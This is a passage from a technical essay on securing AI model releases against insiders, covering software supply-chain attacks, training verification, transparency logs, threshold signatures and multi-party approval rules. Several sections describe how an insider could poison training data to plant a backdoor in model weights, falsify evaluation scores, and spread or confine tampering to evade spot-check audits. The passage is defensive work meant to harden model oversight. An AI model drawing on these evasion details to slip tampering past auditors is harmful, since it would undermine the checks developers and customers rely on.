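| Alert when a failed run publishes something | TanStack | The other four |
| Waiting period before installing | TanStack, LiteLLM | SolarWinds, xz |

A policy on source and review accepts a package only if signed evidence shows who changed its source code, that the project's protections were on, and that the required review took place. SLSA's specification now covers such evidence. A customer with this policy would have refused the Red Hat packages because no reviewer had seen the changes. The policy wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who had the authority to add code and whose fellow maintainer trusted that code. SLSA's strictest source level therefore requires a second reviewer.

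The alert on failed runs takes little effort to set up. Both runs in which TanStack's attackers published their packages ended in failure, but standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert would have exposed the attack within minutes. It would only have worked once, though, because the next attacker can avoid breaking the tests.

A waiting period helps when other people examine the release during it. *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), from an open-source maintainer's newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, recommends one because provenance can't show whether the person who published a package controlled their own computer. The maintainer had nearly fallen for the campaign that took over the Axios library. Malware from Axios later reached OpenAI's signing job. Waiting three days would have protected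 a customer from the malware in TanStack and LiteLLM, but not from the malware in xz, which took 34 days to be discovered.

Independent rebuilding comes closest to testing what the release process did. A second party builds the same source code on its own machines and compares its result's digest with that of the published program. The method needs a reproducible build, so developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps or the order in which the computer lists files. This is a lot of work, but Debian's tests reproduce more than nine in ten of its packages. For each release of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, several developers build the program separately and publish signed digests of the result.

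SolarWinds adopted the idea after its own attack and now compares builds from separate environments, so an attacker would have to alter every build in the same way. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Orion's source code is secret, so an insider with access to every environment could still defeat it.

Whether rebuilding xz could have exposed the backdoor depended on where the rebuilder started. Anyone who used Jia Tan's signed archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and the matching digests would have looked reassuring. Starting from the public repository would have produced a clean program and a mismatch, but the rebuilder would still have had to notice one malicious difference among many harmless ones. The result of a rebuild also depends on the tools. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler (the program that turns source code into a finished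 program) can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. Rebuilders who all use that compiler will get the same backdoor.

### What carries over to training a model

Each of these attacks has a likely counterpart at the example lab:

- As at SolarWinds, a hidden program on the training cluster could swap a data file while the training job reads it, and restore the original afterwards.
- As at TanStack, an outside contractor's experiment could write poisoned examples to a shared store of prepared data, which the final training run then reads.
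- As at LiteLLM, someone could point the job that signs W at a different folder of weights.
- As with xz, a trusted engineer could simply choose the data.

The isolation used in software release systems also suits model training. The machines that train the model shouldn't hold the release key or any identity token that can sign the weights W. A separate system should compute the digest of the weights, as the signed training records discussed earlier also require. Experiments should have read-only access to the store of approved data. The lab should also raise an alarm if anyone requests a signature on weights from a run that crashed or failed its tests. These are ordinary engineering measures, although running an entire training cluster inside enclaves would need new research.

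Independent rebuilding is less practical for large AI models than for ordinary software, partly because training is expensive. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that would cost about $62 million. The rebuilder would also need the training data, which most companies keep secret.

The second difficulty is that repeating the training usually gives a different digest, because computers round as they go. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition, and thousands of them add numbers in whatever order the results arrive. The small differences between runs grow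 over the many steps of training.

The rebuilder could instead compare how the two models behave. That would reveal a large difference in ability or political slant, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which is the main thing the comparison is meant to find.

### Repeating part of a training run

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer save checkpoints, the settings and the order of the data. A verifier then repeats a few segments between checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones. Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) both constructed false records that passed such checks. The attacker in their work wants to claim to have trained a model without doing the training. An insider at a lab has a different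 aim, since the lab does train the model and the insider changes only some of the data.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats ten at random, using 1% of the original computation. If the insider altered the data in one segment, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. If the insider spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 segments, the auditor has about a 94% chance of repeating at least one of them. But each of those segments would contain only one undeclared document, whose effect could easily be smaller than the rounding differences the auditor has to allow for. Unless the auditor can repeat a segment exactly, the insider can therefore make the tampering hard to find by confining it to one segment, or hard to recognise by spreading it over many.

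Two projects have shown that training can be repeated exactly, at least for smaller models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round. When a number was so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer recorded the direction and the auditor rounded the same way. They obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, both for an image classifier with about 23 million parameters and for the smallest version of GPT-2.

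*Verde*, which the company Gensyn published in 2025, fixes the order of the calculations instead, so that different chips get the same bits. It is designed for a customer who gives the same training job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee compares their checkpoints halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the disagreement began, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step that differs. The referee then repeats a single operation from that step to see who was wrong. Settling a dispute therefore takes little computation, but both providers still have to carry out the whole run, and at least one has to be honest. Fixing the order also slows the chips down.

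Other methods verify training without repeating it. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just been trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used this effect to check whether a checkpoint was trained on the data its trainer declared. The check takes little compute and can expose a trainer who replaced much of the data. It would probably miss an insider who left all the declared data in place and added a few hundred documents.

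A zero-knowledge proof could cover every training step without revealing the data or the weights. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. Proofs of a model's answers have become much faster since then, but training takes vastly more computation than evaluation.

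All of these methods check only that the declared data and settings produced these weights. If the declared data is poisoned, repeating the training exactly reproduces the backdoor, just as a rebuild from Jia Tan's archive would have reproduced the one in xz.

For now, the example lab would benefit most from repeating the last stages of training in full. A second team could start from the signed checkpoint from the end of the long first stage and repeat the fine-tuning on separate machines. Fine-tuning on written examples takes a small fraction of the computing power, and it uses the private data that an employee is best placed to poison. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples, and a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different example. The second team could take the recorded examples as given and check that they led to the recorded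 weights, but it would also need to check that the model, not an engineer, wrote those examples.

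## Can public logs expose an insider after the fact?

The attackers who published malware through LiteLLM deleted the records of the release about 15 minutes later, but they couldn't have deleted an entry in a public transparency log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) notes that attackers can hide the usual traces of a compromised release, such as the build system's logs. If the example lab enters W, E and D in a transparency log, an insider who signs a false record leaves a lasting trace, but someone still has to find the record and recognise it as false.

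### How a log proves what it contains

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest, the root, remains. A log with eight entries looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
         h1-4              h5-8
        /    \            /    \
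     h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. If anyone changes, removes or reorders an entry, the root changes too.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. Suppose D is entry 3. The operator gives the cloud company three digests: h1-2, h5-8 and the digest of entry 4. The company hashes D and combines the result with the digest of entry 4 to get h3-4. It combines h3-4 with h1-2 to get h1-4, then combines h1-4 with h5-8 to get the root. If this matches the signed root, D is in the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proof for a log of this size, also with three digests.

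Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more digest. A proof for a log of 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) therefore needs 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the cloud company saved the log's root, h1-4, when the log had four entries. Now the log has eight. The operator supplies h5-8, and the company combines the two digests. If the result is the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Most consistency proofs need more digests than this, but even for a billion entries they take up only about a kilobyte.

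### Different histories for different people

Both proofs rely on a signed root, and two people may have received different roots. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the cloud company one that contains a false approval and the example lab one without it. Each version would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Anyone who stole the operator's signing key could do the same without the operator's knowledge.

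Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose having independent witnesses sign the root as well. Applied to a log, the method works as follows:

1. Each witness remembers the last root it signed.
2. When the log grows, the operator sends the witnesses the new root and a consistency proof.
3. A witness signs the new root only if the proof shows that the log still contains everything it contained before.
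4. Customers' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Whether witnesses can prevent an operator from showing conflicting histories depends on how many signatures customers require. If there are ten witnesses and customers require five signatures, the operator can show one history to five witnesses and another to the other five, even if all ten are honest. If customers require seven, two histories need 14 signatures in total, so at least four witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the operator would have to corrupt at least four.

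Syta and colleagues tested their system, CoSi, with 8,000 simulated witnesses. It combined their signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes in roughly two seconds. Collecting the signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's software for certificate logs took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

Witnesses can deter misuse even if they can't judge whether a statement is true. Syta and colleagues argue that a signing key is less useful to a secretive attacker if every use of it becomes public. They mention governments and criminals who might coerce or bribe a software company to send a compromised update to particular users. Suppose someone threatens the example lab's release manager to get approval for an altered configuration meant for a single customer. The customer's software would reject the approval unless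 it was in the log, where the manager's colleagues could see it. The manager could truthfully say that there was no way to sign it in secret.

The risk of exposure through a public log deters only people who need secrecy. An attacker who needs the altered model for just an hour may not mind being discovered the next day. Attackers also may not expect to be caught if the false record looks routine.

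### What has to happen for someone to notice

A log can expose an insider only if checkers reject statements that aren't in it, because otherwise the insider can keep a false record out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that signers may submit only some of their statements, and advise checkers to refuse any statement without a receipt, the log's signed proof of inclusion.

Someone also has to watch the log. Rekor-monitor, a program that Trail of Bits has improved, alerts the owners of an identity when someone signs with that identity, and checks that nobody has altered earlier entries. Owners have to set it up themselves, and in December 2025 a hosted service that would alert subscribers was still only an idea. At the example lab, alerts about the evaluation team's account shouldn't go to the administrator who could misuse it.

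Finally, whoever monitors the logs needs to know what should have been signed, as an attack in September 2026 showed. Attackers took over the registries for internet addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as (Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa). They redirected other people's addresses to convince certificate authorities that they owned them. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports that they obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts 32 in total, including those for other organisations, based on public certificate logs.

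Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the certificate authorities. The certificates were genuine, but the owners of the addresses had never requested them, which was the sign that something was wrong. Google also used the logs to find and block certificates for other organisations that the attackers had targeted.

The logs didn't prevent the attack. According to Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt revoked its certificates for Google's domains four to six days after issuing them. The attackers could have impersonated those sites in the meantime. Google now urges companies to watch the logs for every domain they own, including unused ones.

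### Unexpected signatures and expected ones

An owner can spot a signature that nobody requested, but it is much harder to spot an expected signature on a bad object because the log entry looks normal.

| What an insider at the example lab does | What appears in the log | Who could notice from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the release key signs other weights as "version 1.0" | Two different W records for one version | Anyone who watches |
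| Administrator signs a false score through the evaluation account | An E that the team never produced | The evaluation team |
| Evaluator runs the test but enters a better score | One E, on the expected day | Nobody |
| Engineer poisons the training data | One W, on the expected day | Nobody |
| Colleague misleads the release manager with a false summary | One D, on the expected day | Nobody |

With log alerts, TanStack's maintainers could have learned within minutes that someone was signing unplanned releases. A log would not have helped with xz, because a maintainer signed a release everyone was expecting.

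The table assumes that people can read the logged records. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* reports that the newer version of Rekor, its public log, doesn't store attestations, so users have to keep them elsewhere. An outsider reading the log would see that the release key had signed twice but might not learn that both records were labeled "version 1.0".

An entry that looked normal can still become useful if someone later discovers a backdoor in the weights. The log shows which W covered those weights and the latest date on which the lab could have signed it. It doesn't show the earliest date, because an insider can sign a record in March and submit it in October. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the order of entries may differ from the order in which people signed them. The cloud company could therefore reject any approval that entered the log more than a day after the date written in it.

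### Whose signature is it?

Birkholz and colleagues describe signed statements as "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't plausibly deny having made them. Cryptography alone shows only that someone used a certain key or account. Under their threat model, nobody can frame a signer as long as everyone keeps control of their keys and identity systems. But an insider may control those systems or know a colleague's password.

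A log of the approvals for LiteLLM's malicious release would have listed the two engineers whose tokens the attackers had stolen. The Sigstore flaw could also have led investigators to blame the wrong person, since an attacker with one stolen token could keep signing as its owner.

A permanent log can make wrongful blame worse, because the lab can't remove the entry after clearing the person it names. The lab can only add a correction, which people may not read. A guilty employee may also escape blame by claiming that someone stole their credentials, since the log entry would look the same either way.

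Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the log, such as which device sent the request and whether the employee was in the building. The lab should keep this evidence where neither the employee nor the account administrator can edit it. It should also give each AI agent its own identity, or the agent's signatures will appear to come from whoever started it.

The lab could also notify employees whenever an entry appears in their name, using a channel the account administrator doesn't control. An employee who objects within the hour is more believable than one who objects after a scandal. But silence wouldn't prove guilt, since the employee might be on holiday or afraid of the manager who misused the account.

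### Logs already in use

#### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the system that recorded the false Google certificates, is the most established of these logs. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Google Chrome rejects a website certificate from a public authority unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs run by different operators. Certificates valid for more than 180 days usually need receipts from three logs. The Hacker News reports that no website certificate from eMudhra's compromised keys was in the logs before Chrome blocked the authorities, so this rule also protected Chrome's users from those keys.

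Chrome's engineers monitor the logs too. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes frequent checks that each log is available, includes the certificates it should and hasn't changed its history. The engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

The receipts that browsers normally check are promises to log a certificate, not proof that it has been logged. Syta and colleagues noted that an attacker who secretly controlled one certificate authority and two logs could exploit this. Chrome also stops enforcing the logging requirement if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days, so a neglected computer may accept certificates that nobody has logged.

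#### Rekor

Sigstore added witnessing to version 2 of Rekor in November 2025, but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for its public service for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to users' software, and so will the move to post-quantum cryptography. Most users of the public service will therefore keep signing into a log without built-in witnesses.

Independent witnesses are also scarce. transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, describes a working network called ArmoredWitness that can serve many logs. A single Google team, TrustFabric, runs it, so it gives a customer who distrusts Google little more assurance than one witness would. In April 2026, the same team was still preparing its newer public witnesses for full service, according to the site. Sigsum, a separate logging project, already offers a ready-made verifier policy that uses production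 logs and witnesses.

#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple announced the service in 2024 and promised to list the digest of every production version of its server software in a public log. An iPhone sends data only to servers that prove, by remote attestation, that they are running a listed version. An Apple insider who wanted to run altered software would therefore have to list it publicly first. Apple also promised to release the software for researchers to inspect, but they might still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

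#### SCITT

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the idea to any signed statement about a product, including test results and release approvals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published the architecture in June 2026. A companion standard, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies how software should communicate with such a log. By October, it was complete except for final editing.

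A SCITT log must record its rules about whose statements it accepts, so an administrator who adds an unauthorised signer to those rules leaves an entry in the log.

The standard also lets an operator return the log to an earlier state if the receipt key has been stolen. A dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to erase an entry it wants to hide. Witnesses would notice, because they would have signed later roots.

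### Logging an unreleased model

An AI developer might not want a public log to reveal that a model exists, let alone how it scored. It can publish a commitment instead, and open it later:

```
commitment = hash of (record, random number)
```

To open the commitment, the lab reveals the record and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the score were the only secret part of E, a competitor could try each of the 1,001 possible scores until the hash matched.

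The timing of the entries could still reveal something, since a burst of commitments might suggest that a release is near. Birkholz and colleagues note that even hashes can reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products. The lab could avoid this by combining each day's commitments into a Merkle tree of fixed size, padded with random entries, and publishing only the root at the same time every day.

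Commitments also give the lab a new way to choose its best result, because it could commit to ten evaluations and open only the one that passed. To prevent this, the lab could number its evaluations and promise to open all of them by a certain date. A missing number would then be obvious, but a test that nobody recorded would still go unnoticed.

Outsiders can't look for suspicious records until the lab opens the commitments, but employees can if the lab lets them see the records behind each day's root. The release manager could check the list for approvals the manager didn't sign. Commitments could also protect evidence from executives. If an executive deletes a bad evaluation, an employee who kept a copy, with its random number and inclusion proof, could show a regulator that the record existed before the release. But nobody can open the commitment if every copy of the random number is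 lost, so the lab should leave a copy with an outside auditor.

No leading AI developer appears to publish commitments like these for its unreleased models. An NVIDIA tool enters signed validation evidence in Rekor by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, but this isn't a record of NVIDIA's models. Schnabl and colleagues have proposed audits that would publish each signed result in a transparency log. Bicakci describes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use a secret model to help score grant applications. An enclave would sign the result along with hashes of the application, the scoring rules and the model. An insider who changed a score afterwards would leave a mismatch, but the hashes would match even if the model's original score was unfair.

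## What does requiring several approvers add?

A rule that requires several approvers can stop a lone insider from completing a false approval, whereas a log can expose one only after someone has signed it. The example lab's record D names the head of safety and the release manager as approvers, but it has only the release manager's signature. Anyone who controls the release manager's signing key can therefore approve a model alone. The lab could collect a separate signature from each approver, or split one signing key among several people. It could also use different keys for each duty, so that a key stolen from one can't be used for another.

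### Separate signatures

In the simplest arrangement, each approver has a key and signs the same record. The cloud company's verifier policy lists the approvers' public keys and the number of signatures required, such as two of three. Since each signature is tied to a particular key, an investigator can see whose keys were used to approve the release.

The checking software has to count only one signature from each key. Otherwise, one approver could reach the threshold by signing more than once. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for protecting software updates, requires this of users' software. Software can't detect when two different keys belong to the same person, so the lab has to check that when it registers them.

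Separate signatures are easy to manage. Approvers can sign on different days, and when one leaves, the lab removes that person's key from the policy. Two approvers can also use different algorithms, which gives a benefit similar to that of OpenSSH's hybrid signatures if both must sign.

### Splitting one key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the lab wants any two of three people to be able to use a key, and the key is the number 7. The lab chooses a random slope, say 3, and gives each person one point on the line 7 + 3x:

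```
share 1 (x = 1):   10
share 2 (x = 2):   13
share 3 (x = 3):   16
```

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. The holders of shares 1 and 2 can calculate it as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Someone who has only share 1 learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so the size of a share gives no hint. To require three people, the lab would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

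If the holders had to reassemble the key for every signature, the computer that did so could keep a copy. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a method that avoids this. It works because an Ed25519 signature contains the number S = r + k·a, which uses the key a only in a multiplication and an addition. The holders of shares a1 and a2 know that a = 2·a1 − a2, so each can calculate a part of S alone:

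```
holder 1:   r1 + k·2·a1
holder 2:   r2 − k·a2
sum:        r + k·a          (where r = r1 + r2)
```

The full protocol has three steps:

1. Each holder who is taking part picks fresh random numbers and sends a coordinating program public values that fix them.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and all of these values. Each holder checks them and returns a part of the signature.
3. The coordinator adds the parts together.

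The coordinator never learns a secret. Even an attacker who controls the coordinator and all but one of the required holders can't forge a signature. But holders must never reuse their random numbers, because that could let another participant recover the key.

The result verifies as an ordinary signature under a single public key, so the cloud company could check it with the Ed25519 software it already has. But the company can't tell who signed, or even whether the lab split the key at all, since a signature from an administrator who holds the whole key would look the same.

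*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable threshold schemes, which reveal every signer, from private ones, which hide both the signers and the number required. Boneh and Komlo's TAPS scheme (2022) hides both from the public but lets anyone with a secret tracing key identify the signers. The example lab could give that key to an outside auditor, who would have no reason to deliberately lose it after a bad release.

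A split key is most vulnerable when it is created. If one trusted person or machine generates the key and hands out the shares, that person or machine may keep a copy of the whole key, much as eMudhra's script left private keys in the memory of its ceremony computer. The holders can instead generate the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. Connolly and colleagues let users choose either method.

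Employees may also keep their key shares when they leave. The lab can issue new shares for the same public key, but the old shares still work together. Two former employees with old shares could sign for a two-of-three key until the lab replaced the public key as well.

FROST also relies on the same mathematics as ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. If the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 make it practical to compute a signing key from a 256-bit public key, an attacker could sign without any holder's approval.

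### Separate keys for separate duties

TUF limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the work among four main roles. Each role has its own keys and can require several signatures.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for all the roles | Offline |
| Targets | The digests of the files that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
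| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | Online, for an automated job |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a connected machine uses it constantly. A thief could use it to hide new updates for a while, but not to add a malicious file, because that requires the targets keys. The snapshot role prevents an attacker from combining old and new lists that were never current at the same time.

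The example lab already separates duties to some extent, since different keys sign W, E and D. An evaluator can't approve a release, and the release manager can't sign a score. But each role still needs only one key to sign. For D, the lab also needs a threshold to set how many insiders it takes to sign, because separate duties only limit what an insider can do with a key.

### How much safer is a threshold?

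Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any given approver in a year, whether by theft, bribery or deception, and these chances are independent. The 5% is only an illustration. With a single approver, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. With a two-of-three rule, the attacker needs at least two approvers:

```
exactly two:   3 × 0.05² × 0.95  =  0.7125%
all three:     0.05³             =  0.0125%
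total:                              0.725%
```

The 3 in the first line is the number of possible pairs. The same method for three of five gives 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

Real approvers have things in common. They may answer to the same manager, use the same type of laptop, or read the release on the same misleading screen. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one such cause captures all of them. In the other 98% of cases, the earlier figures apply:

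```
risk with a common cause = 2% + 98% × (risk without one)
```

| Rule | Risk if approvers are independent | Risk with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 10.4% |

Going from one approver to two of three removes more than half of the risk, even with the common cause. Adding more approvers after that lowers the risk very little, because the total can't fall below 2%. If the lab kept the two-of-three rule and halved the common cause to 1%, the risk would fall to 1.7%, which is lower than any number of additional approvers could make it. The lab could do this by choosing approvers with different managers and different devices, or by including someone from another organisation. Each approver should also fetch W and E with separate software.

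The last row of the table shows that a rule requiring "any two engineers" can be worse than having a single approver, because an attacker with ten people to choose from has many possible pairs. LiteLLM had such a rule the week attackers used two engineers' tokens to release malware. The lab should keep the list of approvers short or specify which roles must sign.

The number of approvers matters more if one of them is the attacker. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker needs only one of the other two approvers, which gives a 9.75% chance of success if the others are independent. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker needs two of the other four, which lowers the chance to 1.4%. A lab that mainly fears a dishonest approver therefore has more reason to use five approvers than a lab that fears stolen laptops.

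### The power to block

Under an m-of-n rule, a release can still go ahead if n − m approvers are missing, so blocking it takes n − m + 1 people. That is one person under a two-of-two rule, two under a two-of-three rule, and three under a three-of-five rule.

An unreachable approver can block an approval just as a hostile one can. If each approver independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night, a two-of-two rule will have too few approvers available 19% of the time, a two-of-three rule 2.8%, and a three-of-five rule 0.9%. This is the main reason to prefer two of three to two of two, although a two-of-three rule roughly triples the risk of a false approval.

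Delay is usually tolerable when releasing a model, but it can be dangerous when withdrawing one. If withdrawal also requires two of three signatures, an insider who planted a backdoor could keep the model running by recruiting one colleague. The lab should therefore let any one approver withdraw a model and require the full threshold to restore it. A hostile approver could then take the service offline, which might be expensive, but everyone would notice and the others could reverse it.

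Expiry dates also affect who gains from blocking. The lab's revised D lasts one month, so approvers can eventually stop the model by refusing to renew it. An approval that expires is safer than one that lasts until people agree to end it, but it gives reluctant approvers a lot of bargaining power.

FROST adds a technical way to block a signing attempt. Every holder chosen for the attempt has to finish it, so any one of them can make it fail by refusing to answer or sending a false part. The coordinator can identify who sent a false part and try again with someone else. FROST doesn't detect refusals, so the surrounding software has to. An extension called ROAST lets signing succeed despite refusals and false parts.

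### Where the threshold has to apply

The lab may require several approvers at one point and leave a way around them at another.

| Action | What an insider could do if it takes only one person |
|---|---|
| Approving a release | Approve a model that nobody else has examined |
| Using the signing key | Sign D without anyone's approval |
| Changing the verifier policy | Reduce the required number to one, or turn the check off |
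| Appointing approvers | Register two accounts they control |

Many companies collect approvals in an internal web tool, which then requests one signature from a hardware security module (HSM). Two people may have clicked "approve", but the signature shows the cloud company only that somebody could use the key. An administrator of the web tool could produce the same signature without either approver. If both approvers sign D with their own keys, the tool can only pass their signatures along.

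An administrator with sole power over the last two actions can undo the first two. The attackers at LiteLLM used the owner's powers in this way to switch off a restriction they couldn't get past by asking. Resetting accounts can have the same effect as appointing approvers. If approvers use keyless signing and one administrator can reset their logins, that administrator can sign as all of them.

TUF also uses a threshold to protect the list of keys. A new root file must have enough signatures to meet both the old file's threshold and its own. For example, if the current file requires two signatures and its replacement requires three, at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones must sign. A key on both lists counts toward both thresholds. An administrator therefore can't simply publish a list that contains only their own keys. But an attacker who controls enough root keys can replace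 everything, and according to the specification, safe recovery is then nearly impossible.

The example lab could write its rules like this, with two outside reviewers as additional approvers:

```
release a model        head of safety, release manager
                       and one outside reviewer
withdraw a model       any one approver
restore a model        same as a release
change these rules     three of the four approvers,
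                       and the cloud company
replace an approver    same as changing the rules
```

These rules specify roles, so two people from the release team can't approve a model on their own. They also restrict executives, who could dismiss a head of safety for refusing to sign but couldn't appoint a more compliant one without the agreement of three approvers and the cloud company. Releases would have to wait until those parties agreed on a successor. The cloud company has to keep its own copy of these rules, as it does with the verifier policy.

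### Rules for changing and releasing

Some published rules on multi-party control make it harder to copy a model's weights, and others make it harder to change or release a model.

The most precise public rule on changes comes from the source track that SLSA (2025) introduced in version 1.2 of its specification. Under SLSA's *Source*, the highest level, Level 4, requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected source code. The author can be one of them, so each change needs at least one other person. Several conditions prevent people from evading the rule:

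- The approval applies to the final version, so an author can't add something after the review.
- It applies to one place, such as a particular branch of a project. Moving reviewed code elsewhere normally needs a new review.
- The system has to show reviewers clearly what the change would do.

The specification defines a trusted person as a human, so two AI agents couldn't approve each other's code. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence its identity or code. The exemption suits a program that updates software libraries in a fixed way. An AI agent that follows one employee's instructions would be a poor candidate, because the employee could use it to avoid the second reviewer.

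Under SLSA, a project's administrators can change its security policies, and the specification doesn't require a second person to approve the change. But it does require continuous evidence that the controls were on. If an administrator turns off the review rule, the record of continuous protection ends and has to start again from a later version. A customer who checks for gaps in this record can refuse code added during one.

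Requiring several approvers works well for training code, data filters and system prompts, because people can read them. It works badly for model weights, because a reviewer can't tell what a change does by comparing two sets of a trillion numbers. Reviewers have to examine how the lab produced the weights and how they performed in tests.

Banerjee and Aarne apply the idea to AI more directly. They call for several parties to authorise any decision to deploy a model, change a training dataset or update a data filter. They also recommend that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and that logs record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. They acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. They are making recommendations for a field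 they consider underdeveloped, and they don't specify how many approvers there should be or who should appoint them.

### Rules for copying

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, for its widely cited guide to securing model weights. The guide sets out five security levels but covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It describes integrity as important but leaves it out of scope. One level 3 proposal is to let staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying, since most work doesn't require unrestricted access to them. An engineer using such an interface would find the weights hard to steal but might still be allowed to retrain them.

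RAND has also published a list of controls that includes encrypting weights and restricting access by role and privilege. Both reduce the number of people who can act, but each authorised person can still act alone.

Multi-party approval is easy to confuse with multi-factor authentication, another common control, in which one person proves their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Multi-factor authentication helps against a stolen password but does nothing against an employee who logs in legitimately and then misuses the access.

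A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk about protecting data centres and model weights, described level 3 as protection against organised cybercriminals or insiders. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but noted that companies don't publish this. Even if the guess is right, a company could reach level 3 against theft without any particular rule about who may release a model.

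The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the testing and security of the most advanced models. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, companies that sign the code must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could arise. A developer could use such a scenario to examine what would happen if an insider secretly altered a model.

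The code could also encourage stricter approval rules. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. If leading developers required several signatures for a release, regulators could argue that others should do the same.

### What developers have said

Developers' public commitments are clearest about access to model weights. When Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it listed controls including two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. OpenAI's governance framework mentions a similar control for unreleased weights. Both companies' controls are useful against an insider who wants to take a model to a competitor or a foreign government.

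The companies describe committees and reviews for releases. These involve many people but may leave the final decision to a few, as at OpenAI. No leading developer appears to have published a rule requiring signatures from several named people to release a model or to change the list of approvers.

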